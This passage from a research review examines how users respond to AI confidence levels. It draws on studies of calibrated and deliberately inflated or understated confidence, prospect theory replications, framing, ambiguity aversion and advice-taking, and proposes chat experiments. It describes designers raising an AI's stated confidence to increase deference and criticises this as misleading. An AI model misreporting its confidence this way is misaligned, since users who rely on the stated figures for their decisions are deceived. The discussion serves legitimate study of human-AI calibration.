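The likely reason is that the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. It was right on 90% of the paintings, while participants without advice were right on 64%. Anything that made participants defer more often would have raised their accuracy, and the gains were larger on the two tasks where the advice was most accurate. Extra deference does harm when the user knows more than the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they described their methods as unsuitable for practical use.

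They also accepted that the altered advice can mislead users, which is the main objection to the practice. A percentage presented as the chance of being right is false if the system has deliberately raised it. It can also do harm, because users rely on it for decisions that the designer did not foresee. For example, someone who can tolerate a 10% risk of error, but not 20%, would check an answer labelled "80% sure" but might act at once if the system had raised the label to "91% sure".

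Overstatement may also stop working once users learn how often the system is right. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants the advice's overall accuracy but gave no feedback on individual questions. Li and Steyvers did give that feedback, including to a group with an overconfident AI. This group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong verdicts in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten of the 50 trials, when they still accepted 92% of its correct ones.

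Chatbot users would probably learn more slowly. In that experiment, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong verdicts almost perfectly, with a discrimination of about 0.998, well above the values for language models on factual questions. Participants also got immediate feedback, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice may never find out whether it was right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) warns that people may not notice miscalibration and may take the stated score as accurate.

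But a regular user who can check the answers would have good reason to discount the stated confidence. Among 50 answers labelled "91% sure", they would expect four or five errors but find about ten if the true accuracy is 80%. Once the user reads "91%" as 80%, the correction no longer works. If prospect theory is right about the weights, the user would again give this 80% a weight of only 0.68 when choosing, and the system would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect.

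Users can learn to correct for distorted confidence figures as long as higher figures still mean higher accuracy. But the printed version of Nizri and colleagues' formula converts every probability above about 91% to a figure over 100%. If the display stops at 100%, users can no longer distinguish an answer with an 8% risk of error from one with a 1% risk.

Later experiments show that the effect of miscalibration depends on its kind. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was well calibrated and by only 2 when it was miscalibrated, meaning high for wrong answers or low for right ones. This result is compatible with that of Vodrahalli and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because they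 made all the advice more confident but kept its ranking from least to most confident.

Another way to make an AI's confidence more useful is to take account of the user's own confidence when setting it. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some situations, even a rational person can't make the best decisions from calibrated confidence alone, and proposes this as a remedy. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that perfect alignment between the user's confidence and the AI's can help people learn the best decision policy more efficiently.

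Understating confidence can have benefits. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a neural network that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its verdicts.

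Only the group with the cautious network became better calibrated. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between their estimates and the actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices were far too confident at first, and the cautious network made them more cautious. They did not become better than the other groups at telling which cells were cancerous.

So exaggerating confidence can help people who should defer to a better adviser, while understating it can help people who need to learn their own limits. A system that adjusts its figures for one purpose will mislead users who have the other. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects covert misreporting, even for teaching, and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and making any adjustment explicit.

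## Checking which gamble and framing results carry over to chat

All five predictions rest on choices that students and university staff made decades ago. The predictions could fail in chat because the original effects are weaker than they looked, or because a conversation differs from a gamble in ways that change what people choose.

### The replication in 19 countries

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They scaled the amounts to local incomes and, like the original study, used hypothetical money. With all countries combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems came out as they had in 1979.

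The certainty effect appeared in every country, for losses as well as gains. People in every country were also more willing to gamble when the alternative was a sure loss of 3,000 than when it was a sure gain of 3,000. In the combined data, most people took the sure gain and most rejected the sure loss. The two-stage game used to show pseudocertainty also gave the expected result in every country.

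The reflection effect was less consistent at low probabilities. When the options were a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, only three of the 19 countries showed a reversal between gains and losses. The combined sample split almost evenly for both gains and losses, whereas in 1979, 65% had preferred the chance to gain 4,000.

Most of the effects (77%) were smaller than the originals. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices people made, but expected utility theory could account for 44% on its own. Many users may therefore show no certainty effect in a given situation, even if the average user does.

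Ruggeri and colleagues also dropped the question about tours of England, partly because they doubted that everyone would want to go. Their results therefore cover only choices about money, but most questions to a chatbot are about something else.

### Whether noise could produce the certainty effect

Someone who sees the same two gambles twice will often pick a different one the second time, and this random variation can look like a certainty effect.

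A person who follows expected utility theory might give 3,000 a utility of 0.85, on a scale where 4,000 is worth 1. The sure 3,000 then beats an 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.05. If both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, the 3,000 option is better by only 0.0125. If a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 affects each comparison, this person will choose the 3,000 option 84% of the time in the first problem and 60% in the second. The preference seems to weaken when certainty is removed, even though the person gives certainty no extra weight.

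McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get round this problem by asking for valuations. For example, a participant might name the sure amount they value as much as an 80% chance of 4,000, then the amount that, at a 25% chance, they value as much as a 20% chance of 4,000. The two answers should be the same under expected utility theory, but about 2,270 and 3,530 on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates.

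McGranaghan and colleagues found that the valuations of 900 participants did not differ systematically in the direction expected under the certainty effect. The same people also chose between gambles, and noise could make their choices fit the effect even when their valuations showed no underlying preference for it.

But this kind of noise can only pull choices towards an even split, not past it. In 1979, the majority switched from the sure 3,000 to the smaller chance of 4,000. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) proposes counting only experiments in which the majority switches. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the certainty effect and 7% show its reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%.

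Echenique and Tserenjigmid also argue that valuations are themselves biased. If a person's utility for money is curved, errors that are symmetrical in utility become lopsided in money, so average valuations can differ between two tasks even for someone who follows expected utility theory. Shubatt and Yang likewise find that complexity causes systematic errors in valuations.

By the majority test, the replication by Ruggeri and colleagues is ambiguous for the choice between 3,000 and 4,000, because heavy noise would also produce a roughly even split. Their result for the Allais problem is stronger evidence. Removing the same 66% chance of 2,400 from both options doesn't change the difference in expected utility, so with equal noise, people's choices should stay the same. But most people took the sure 2,400 in the first version and the chance of 2,500 in the second.

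Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, accept that the older data can't rule out noise. They therefore gave 115 students 18 pairs of gambles, repeated each pair 11 times and timed every choice. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the times help reveal what they prefer. Suppose a student chooses option A more often than option B among the choices made within every time limit, whether that limit is one second, two seconds or any other. Under a very broad family of models, that student must really prefer A, whatever form the noise takes.

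The method identified a preference in almost 90% of cases, and certainty-effect reversals were common among them. It can miss real reversals but shouldn't produce false ones, so the measured rate is a minimum. However, all the participants were students at one university.

The remaining dispute is more about when the effect appears than whether it exists. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), documents regular departures from expected utility theory that no prominent alternative theory can explain.

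Echenique and Tserenjigmid showed that whether the certainty effect reverses a choice depends heavily on the amounts. They simulated a person who obeys prospect theory exactly and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The effect reversed the person's choice in only 383 of them (10.5%), and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average value.

The tax example meets this condition, since a sure $80 is close to the $90 that the alternative saves on average. Many real suggestions will differ more in value. If a chatbot describes one method that is certain to save $80 and another with a 90% chance of saving $300, almost everyone should prefer the second, with or without a certainty effect. So even if the certainty effect is real, it could be too weak to explain a general preference for confident answers.

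The noise critique doesn't support the idea that people like certainty as such. If people preferred the sure loss of 3,000, random errors might lead some of them to gamble, but not most of them.

### Learning the odds from experience

Participants in the 1979 study read the exact odds. A regular chatbot user also has a record of past answers, and people who learn odds from experience often choose differently from people who read them.

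In *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had people choose repeatedly between two buttons without telling them the odds, so participants could learn only from the payoffs. Their choices showed a reversed certainty effect, and they took more risks with gains than with losses.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) directly compared the two ways of learning in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. One group read the odds, while the other drew as many sample outcomes as they liked from each option before making a single choice. Three of the problems were small-stakes versions of problems Kahneman and Tversky had used.

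| Choice | Chose the 3 option after reading the odds | Chose the 3 option after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Win 4 at 80%, or win 3 for sure | 64% | 12% |
| Win 4 at 20%, or win 3 at 25% | 36% | 56% |
| Lose 4 at 80%, or lose 3 for sure | 28% | 56% |

When the 3 option stopped being certain, it lost support among people who read the odds but gained support among those who sampled. A small majority of the samplers also accepted the sure loss, which most of the readers rejected. Each figure comes from only 25 people, but the difference in the top row is far too large to be due to chance.

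Small samples explain part of the difference. People typically drew about 15 times, seven or eight per option. Someone who draws seven times from the 80% gamble has a 21% chance of never seeing a zero and a 58% chance of seeing zeros less often than their true rate of one in five, so the gamble would have looked better than it was to many people.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time, about 60% of users who check ten answers will find no errors. Users who don't check, or who can't recognise a mistake, will notice fewer errors than those who check carefully. Users may come to treat plain answers as nearly certain because they haven't yet noticed an error, even if the certainty effect plays no part.

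Experience should also change how users respond to a hedge. On the 1992 estimates, a first-time user weights a 90% chance of a benefit at 0.71. But about a third of users who have checked ten answers labelled "90% sure" will have found all ten correct. If they respond as the samplers did, they will treat the next such answer as almost certain, and removing the hedge will make little difference to them. So any certainty effect in chat should be strongest among new users.

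This comparison is imperfect, because a user who sees "90% sure" has a description of the odds as well as a record of past answers. The samplers also drew from options whose odds never changed, whereas a chatbot's accuracy varies with the question. Ten good answers about recipes are little evidence that an answer about tax will be right.

### Reading confidence from the source

When an answer carries no number, users have to infer how confident the model is, and their assumptions about machines may influence that judgment. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) found that people saw more confidence in a machine's choices than in a person's, even when the two behaved alike.

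Participants watched another agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated the agent's confidence from 0 to 100. They were told that the agent was sometimes another person and sometimes a robot, but the same rules generated the accuracy and speed of both. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

The gap remained when Colombatto and Fleming dropped the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". The gap was smaller in a quiz about which of two countries had more people, at 63 for the algorithm and 59 for the person. The overall difference was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

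This is probably because people expect machines to be good at some tasks. In the final experiment, participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its answers right and another get 54% right. Both algorithms then performed equally well, but participants still judged the one that had started better to be more confident, by 59 to 55. In the earlier experiments on images and countries, people attributed the most extra confidence to machines at the start, and less as they watched.

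None of these agents wrote text or held a conversation, so the experiments don't show that the same words seem more confident when they come from a chatbot. They do give reason to expect this for factual questions, but less reason for questions about feelings or taste.

They also expose a problem with testing prospect theory by comparing AI advice with human advice. People could prefer the AI's plain answer because they believe the AI is more accurate. This belief affected behaviour in another of the experiments, where participants revised their own choices more often after seeing advice that supposedly came from an algorithm.

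People also saw more confidence in faster choices, whether a person or a robot made them. If this carries over to chat, an instant answer will seem more confident than one that follows a long pause, even though a model may have used the pause to work through the problem more carefully.

Ratings in the fifties and sixties are far from certainty, but they measure how sure the agent seemed, and a user can still doubt an answer from a model that seems sure. By contrast, UC Irvine (2025) reported that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models.

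### Conversational style

An answer's tone can also increase trust without changing the confidence the answer expresses. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a prompt from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

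Half the versions of the assistant were highly conversational and half were not. People trusted the conversational versions more. Liao and Sundar trace the difference to a common assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made this assumption less likely to come to mind.

Prospect theory doesn't apply to this result, which involves neither a sure gain nor a stated probability. But the result does complicate comparisons between plain and hedged answers, because a hedge often changes the tone as well as the stated confidence and can make a reply sound either more formal or more human. An experimenter who compares a friendly plain answer with a stiff hedged one could mistake the effect of friendliness for a preference for certainty.

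### Framing and the meaning of a number

The disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper is the standard demonstration that describing outcomes as gains or losses can change people's choices. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes.

One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second programme had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

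If "200 saved" means exactly 200, the other 400 die and the two versions describe the same outcomes. Prospect theory attributes the switch to a change in reference point. Lives saved are gains compared with everyone dying, and deaths are losses compared with everyone living.

Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, questioned whether participants read the numbers that way. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. On that reading, the first programme is better when at least 200 people will be saved than when at least 400 will die, so a sensible person could choose it in the first version and reject it in the second.

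The framing effect vanished when Mandel wrote "exactly" before the numbers and came back when he wrote "at least". In a further experiment, most people said they had read the unmodified numbers as "at least", and the effect depended strongly on how they had read them.

Mandel's explanation is disputed. In *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found the effect after removing the ambiguity. His explanation also fits the disease problem better than the 1979 gambles, where people are unlikely to think a sure win of 3,000 could mean 3,500.

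Chatbot answers are closer to the disease problem. A user who reads "this method will save you $80" may well take it to mean $80 or more, and a user who reads "you will owe $80" may fear that the bill could grow. These readings make a plain statement more attractive when it describes a saving and less attractive when it describes a cost. Together they would produce the reversal prospect theory predicts, without any change in the user's attitude to risk.

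The two kinds of statement also differ in completeness. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the risky programme gives both possible results. Similarly, a plain answer covers only what happens if the method works, while a hedged answer includes the possibility that it may not. If users prefer the plain answer, this omission could be part of the reason.

### A question without a fixed reference point

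The disease problem and the 1979 gambles specify what people stand to gain or lose, but a question to a chatbot usually doesn't. The theory's prediction can change depending on what the user expected.

Suppose a user reads in a model's answer that one kind of tax claim will certainly bring a $200 refund and another has an even chance of bringing $400 or nothing. The table uses the 1992 estimates to compare three users who fully believe this answer.

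| Refund the user had expected | Value of the sure $200 | Value of the even chance of $400 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105.9 | 82.0 | Sure $200 |
| $200 | 0 | −63.6 | Sure $200 |
| $400 | −238.3 | −199.1 | Chance of $400 |

The first user sees two possible gains. The third had counted on $400, so the certain refund feels like a sure loss of $200. The theory predicts that the same reply will make the first user cautious and the third bold.

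This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute with ordinary chat logs. A researcher can explain a preference for the certain option by saying that users saw a gain, and a preference for the risky one by saying that they saw a loss. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to set the reference point in advance or ask users what they expect before showing them the answer.

### Checking an answer before acting on it

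Participants in the 1979 study could not improve the odds of a gamble, but a chat user can often check an answer before relying on it. The checked answer is then the sure option, and the user can get to it whether or not the original answer was hedged.

Suppose a model is "90% sure" that a method will save $100, and the user saves nothing if the model is wrong. The user could instead spend $10 worth of effort on a check that always finds a method that works. Checking would leave the user with a sure $90, the same as the average result of relying on the unchecked answer, so someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent.

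On the 1992 estimates, people value a 90% chance of $100 the same as a sure $68, so the user should accept up to $32 worth of effort to make the saving certain. Applied this way, the certainty effect predicts that users will check hedged answers too much. It gives them a reason to want to know about the doubt, because they can then remove it.

The prediction assumes that the user subtracts the effort of checking from the saving. If the user feels the effort as a separate loss, loss aversion lowers the most effort they will accept to just under $10 worth, and the excess checking disappears. A user who regards a plain answer as certain won't check it at all, however often the model is wrong.

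In Liao and Sundar's experiment, some participants had a button for checking whether evidence supported the assistant's claim, some had to press the button before they could continue, some saw only a small icon warning of possible errors, and the rest had none of these. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so.

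Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. The warning icon alone did not lower it, which fits the prediction that a general notice about errors changes little. But that prediction was about choices among a model's suggestions, while Liao and Sundar measured belief in a single claim. People who chose to press the button may also have been more doubtful to begin with.

The experiment shows that many people will check a health claim when doing so takes one click, but most chatbot answers take more effort to verify. It didn't vary how confident the assistant sounded, so it can't show whether a hedge prompts people to check.

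### Taking a risk to be exactly right

Some users may choose a confident answer because they are willing to take a risk. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found, in nine studies with 4,820 participants, that each further unit of error in a forecast bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one therefore matters more to them than an equal difference between two bad forecasts.

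Suppose dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error. A forecaster who is always wrong by 5 units causes a dissatisfaction of 2.24 every time. Another is exactly right half the time and wrong by 12 units otherwise. The second forecaster has a larger average error, 6 units instead of 5, but causes an average dissatisfaction of only 1.73, so a user minimizing average dissatisfaction would choose the second.

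Some people will accept more very bad forecasts in return for more near-perfect ones, as Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains. Dietvorst and Bharti use this willingness to explain why people often prefer human judgement to a more accurate algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict.

The pattern resembles prospect theory's account of losses. If a perfect forecast is the reference point, every error is a loss, and people take risks to avoid a sure loss. The certainty effect can then turn people away from the cautious answer, because an answer that is certain to be slightly wrong is a sure loss.

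In chat, this would favour specific answers over vague ones. A user who asks what a house will sell for may prefer "$412,000" to "somewhere between $380,000 and $450,000", because only the specific figure has a chance of being exactly right. The user could prefer it even knowing that it will probably be wrong.

The argument doesn't extend to every hedge. "Probably $412,000" is just as likely to be exactly right as "$412,000", so a preference for near-perfect answers gives no reason to reject the word "probably". Dietvorst and Bharti also studied forecasting methods, including algorithms and human judgement, not the wording of replies. Their finding could explain a preference for precise answers, which people might mistake for a preference for confident ones.

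### The missing test of losses in chat

No published experiment appears to have compared plain and hedged AI answers under both gain and loss framing. The reflection prediction is therefore untested in chat, even though it best separates the certainty effect from a simple liking for confident answers.

An experiment could offer one group the two ways of saving money described in the earlier predictions and another group the matching penalties. Both groups should see answers in the same tone, with "exactly" before each amount. Participants should say what they expect to save or pay before reading the options, then estimate afterwards how likely each statement is to be true.

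The groups would have to be fairly large. If 60% of people chose the certain option for savings and 40% for penalties, an experiment would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 55% and 45%, it would need about 390 in each group. It makes sense to plan for the smaller difference, given how much most of the 1979 effects shrank in the replication.

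Half the participants could first see how a series of the model's earlier answers turned out. If chat works like the sampling experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, these participants should accept the certain penalty more often than those who only read the stated odds.

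## Separating the certainty effect from other reasons to prefer confident answers

If users in an experiment chose unhedged answers over hedged ones, the certainty effect would be only one possible explanation. Users might instead believe that a confident speaker knows more, dislike unknown odds, or want to avoid checking the answer. Studies of human advisers already help distinguish these explanations.

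### Confidence as a sign of competence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

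Price and Stone explain the preference for overconfident advisers with a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone says that people credit the confident adviser with more correct judgments even when that isn't true.

Under the confidence heuristic, an adviser who says 90% can seem more knowledgeable than one who says 70%, whereas the certainty effect requires an option that people regard as certain. The heuristic also gives no reason to expect a reversal for losses. A user who takes confidence as a sign of competence should prefer the confident model whether the question is about a tax refund or a tax penalty.

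The heuristic doesn't seem to apply to everyone. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This is in tension with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Palmeira and Heath also found that reflective thinking made no difference when the situation was highly certain. If this carries over to chat, even reflective users may not see a model as more expert for hedging on a question they think has a clear answer.

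### Confident speakers who turn out to be wrong

Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility once people learn that the speaker made an error. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript. Jarrett (2007) explains in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that the students found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But when the transcript showed that the witness was wrong about when a thief left the victim's room, they found the doubtful witness more credible.

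In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first, they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

The certainty effect can't explain this switch, because the error changed what people knew about the witnesses but not what anyone stood to gain or lose. In follow-up work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match.

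Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with real incentives. Their 184 participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, received advice and could then revise their guesses. Confident advisers claimed 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones claimed 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Their adviser was either right on all five or wrong on all five.

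On a five-point scale, accurate advisers received an average credibility rating of 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they weren't. Inaccurate advisers were rated lower if they were confident (2.23) than if they weren't (2.84). How far participants moved their guesses towards the advice depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence made no significant difference.

A second experiment, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph with one of the lottery tickets at stake. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice on average, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it fully.

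| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference was statistically significant only when feedback was missing or cost something. Most chat users are in one of those two positions.

The result without feedback doesn't necessarily mean that people made a mistake, though. Someone who knows nothing else about two advisers should give more weight to the one who claims 95% confidence than to the one who claims 30%. The result does show that a speaker can gain influence just by claiming more confidence, and that if nobody can observe the speaker's accuracy, it doesn't limit this influence.

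### Dislike of vague odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they need to draw.

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed that people dislike vague bets mainly because they compare them with clearer ones. When people see a vague bet beside a clear one, they notice how little they know about the vague bet. When they see it alone, they pay much less attention to its vagueness.

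*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes an experiment in which 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100. Students who priced both a clear bet and a vague one offered an average of $24.34 for the clear bet and $14.85 for the vague one. Students who priced only one bet offered an average of $17.94 for the clear bet or $18.42 for the vague one.

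Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the dislike of vague bets disappears when people see only one bet. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that it shrank but persisted. Arlo-Costa and Helzner compared what separate groups of students offered for a bet with a $55 prize. In one pair of groups, the average offer was $15.33 for the clear bet and $5.42 for the vague one. They assigned whole classes to each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a second pair showed a similar gap. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, also found no support for the comparison account among 93 people.

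Ambiguity aversion gives chat users a reason to prefer "80% sure" to "probably". A plain answer states no odds, so ambiguity aversion favours it over either hedge only if the user reads it as certain. If Fox and Tversky are right that ambiguity aversion depends on comparison, vague hedges should matter less to someone reading a single reply than to someone choosing between two, as people do when they supply preference data for training.

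The kind of uncertainty also matters. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021) argue that people dislike betting when they don't know something knowable, but mind much less when the outcome depends on chance. They cite an experiment in which people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. People offered more to bet before anyone had cut the apples open than after someone had counted the seeds. Most factual questions to a chatbot resemble the counted seeds, because somebody already knows the answer. An uncertain answer about a drug dose may therefore bother users more than an uncertain prediction about tomorrow's match.

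### The work a hedge leaves to the user

Users may also prefer confident answers because hedged ones can leave them with more work. Someone who reads "this is probably the right form" has to decide whether to check, and may then have to do the checking.

The condition in which Sah and colleagues sold feedback comes closest to testing this. Low adviser confidence led more participants to spend resources on checking. When the adviser was unconfident, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. Participants bought feedback on an average of 1.58 of the five photographs with an unconfident adviser and 0.63 with a confident one.

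But it didn't make them like the adviser less. In this condition, they rated confident and unconfident advisers as similarly credible. A lottery ticket is also a poor substitute for ten minutes of searching, so the experiment doesn't show whether users resent hedges that create real work.

The same figures suggest that confident advisers could keep their credibility because people check them less and so are less likely to discover their errors. Participants who bought no feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advice and 0.42 towards unconfident advice. Among those who bought some, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

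### Uncertain advice that people didn't mind

None of these experiments fully separates an unsure adviser from uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, using 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice and then forecast uncertain events. In most of the main studies, participants forecast basketball or baseball games scheduled for that day and could earn more for correct forecasts. All the advice in these sports studies was good because it came from well-calibrated betting markets.

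Gaertig and Simmons varied the adviser's confidence separately from the certainty of the advice. An unsure adviser might say "I am not sure" before predicting a win for the Chicago Cubs, while a confident one left those words out. Certain advice named the winner or gave a single score. Uncertain advice could be a probability, a range of scores or a statement that one team was "more likely" to win (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

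Participants rated advisers who were "not sure" lower, as earlier research had found. They did not rate uncertain advice lower overall, and they were no less likely to follow it. The reactions to particular wordings, which the blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes from the paper, are more revealing:

| Wording | Rating compared with "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
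| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | Same |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |

The final two studies asked participants to choose between two advisers. When one gave certain advice and the other gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the uncertain adviser if that adviser came second, and 83.8% if that adviser came first.

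The exception for "probably" is hard to explain. "The Cubs will probably win" and "the Cubs are more likely to win" give much the same vague information, but participants marked down only the first. Ambiguity aversion and the certainty effect should each count against both statements. People may hear "probably" as the adviser's own hesitation and "more likely" as a fact about the teams. This is a guess, but it would fit the confidence heuristic. The exception matters for chat because a model can so easily add "probably" to an answer.

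These results are strong evidence against the idea that people simply prefer advice that expresses no doubt, but weaker evidence against the certainty effect itself. The effect had little chance to appear, because nobody who follows baseball thinks a win is certain just because an adviser said so. An unhedged prediction may even have made the advisers less credible. A plain answer to a factual question is easier to believe completely, so users might react differently to hedges on such questions than the sports fans did.

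### Adding a confidence interval to a forecast

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies, with 17,615 participants, that measured how people used uncertain advice rather than how they rated it. Participants made a forecast, saw advice and decided how far to use it. In ten of the studies, the advice came from a statistical model, so those studies are closer to AI advice than the earlier work.

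For example, half the participants saw only the model's best prediction for an American football game, which was 45 total points. The others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants could submit their own forecast or the model's, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus.

In the ten sports studies, adding the interval made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the advice. Across all 12 studies, the effect was positive in 11 and statistically significant in seven. In the final study, which asked about other people's preferences, 34.8% of choices went to the advice without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. The 95% interval was wider but just as persuasive, so participants seem to have responded more to the presence of an interval than to how much uncertainty it showed.

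Part of the benefit came from people using the interval to judge their own forecasts. In the final study, when someone's own guess fell outside the 95% interval, showing the interval raised how often people chose the advice from 36% to 46%. When the guess fell inside, the rate went from 32% to 28%, though this drop could be due to chance. People can see from a range whether their own guess is reasonable, and reacting to that doesn't involve a preference for certainty or uncertainty.

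Intervals can also make bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball study, the advice was random, but people chose it 35.4% of the time when it came with an interval and 31.1% of the time when it didn't. In another, which compared good advice with random advice, the effect of adding an interval did not differ significantly between the two. Expressing doubt can therefore increase over-reliance if it makes a poor model look careful.

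Gaertig and Simmons note that all the events in their studies were inherently uncertain, that participants got no feedback on their own choices, and that people may tolerate less uncertainty in medical decisions.

### A proposed test for chat

An experiment could separate the explanations by asking what users would give up for higher confidence at two points on the scale. Participants would use a chat assistant that describes a way to save $100 and gives a confidence of 90%. The experimenter would make that figure true by drawing the answer at random from a set of 100, of which exactly 90 are right. Participants would then state how much of the $100 saving they would give up to swap that answer for one from a set in which all 100 are right. They would do the same for a swap from 60% to 70%.

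Both swaps add ten percentage points. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61 for g, the decision weight rises by 0.29 in the first swap and by 0.06 in the second. Expected utility theory makes the opposite prediction about the sacrifices. Write y for the smaller saving that a participant would just accept:

90% to 100%: u(y) = 0.90 × u(100)

60% to 70%: 0.70 × u(y) = 0.60 × u(100), so u(y) = 0.857 × u(100)

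The acceptable saving is larger in the first case, so the participant should sacrifice less for the swap to certainty than for the swap to 70%. This holds for any utility function in which more money is better. A participant who sacrifices more for certainty therefore departs from the theory, however cautious they are.

In the loss version, participants face a 90% chance of paying a $100 penalty and state how far below $100 a guaranteed penalty would have to be for them to accept it instead. They then state how far below $100 a penalty would have to be for them to accept a 70% chance of paying it instead of a 60% chance of paying $100. The table shows the sacrifices and discounts in dollars, using the 1992 estimates for prospect theory.

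| Swap | If people weight outcomes by probability | If prospect theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, from 90% to 100% | Sacrifice $10 | Sacrifice $32 |
| Saving, from 60% to 70% | Sacrifice $14 | Sacrifice $13 |
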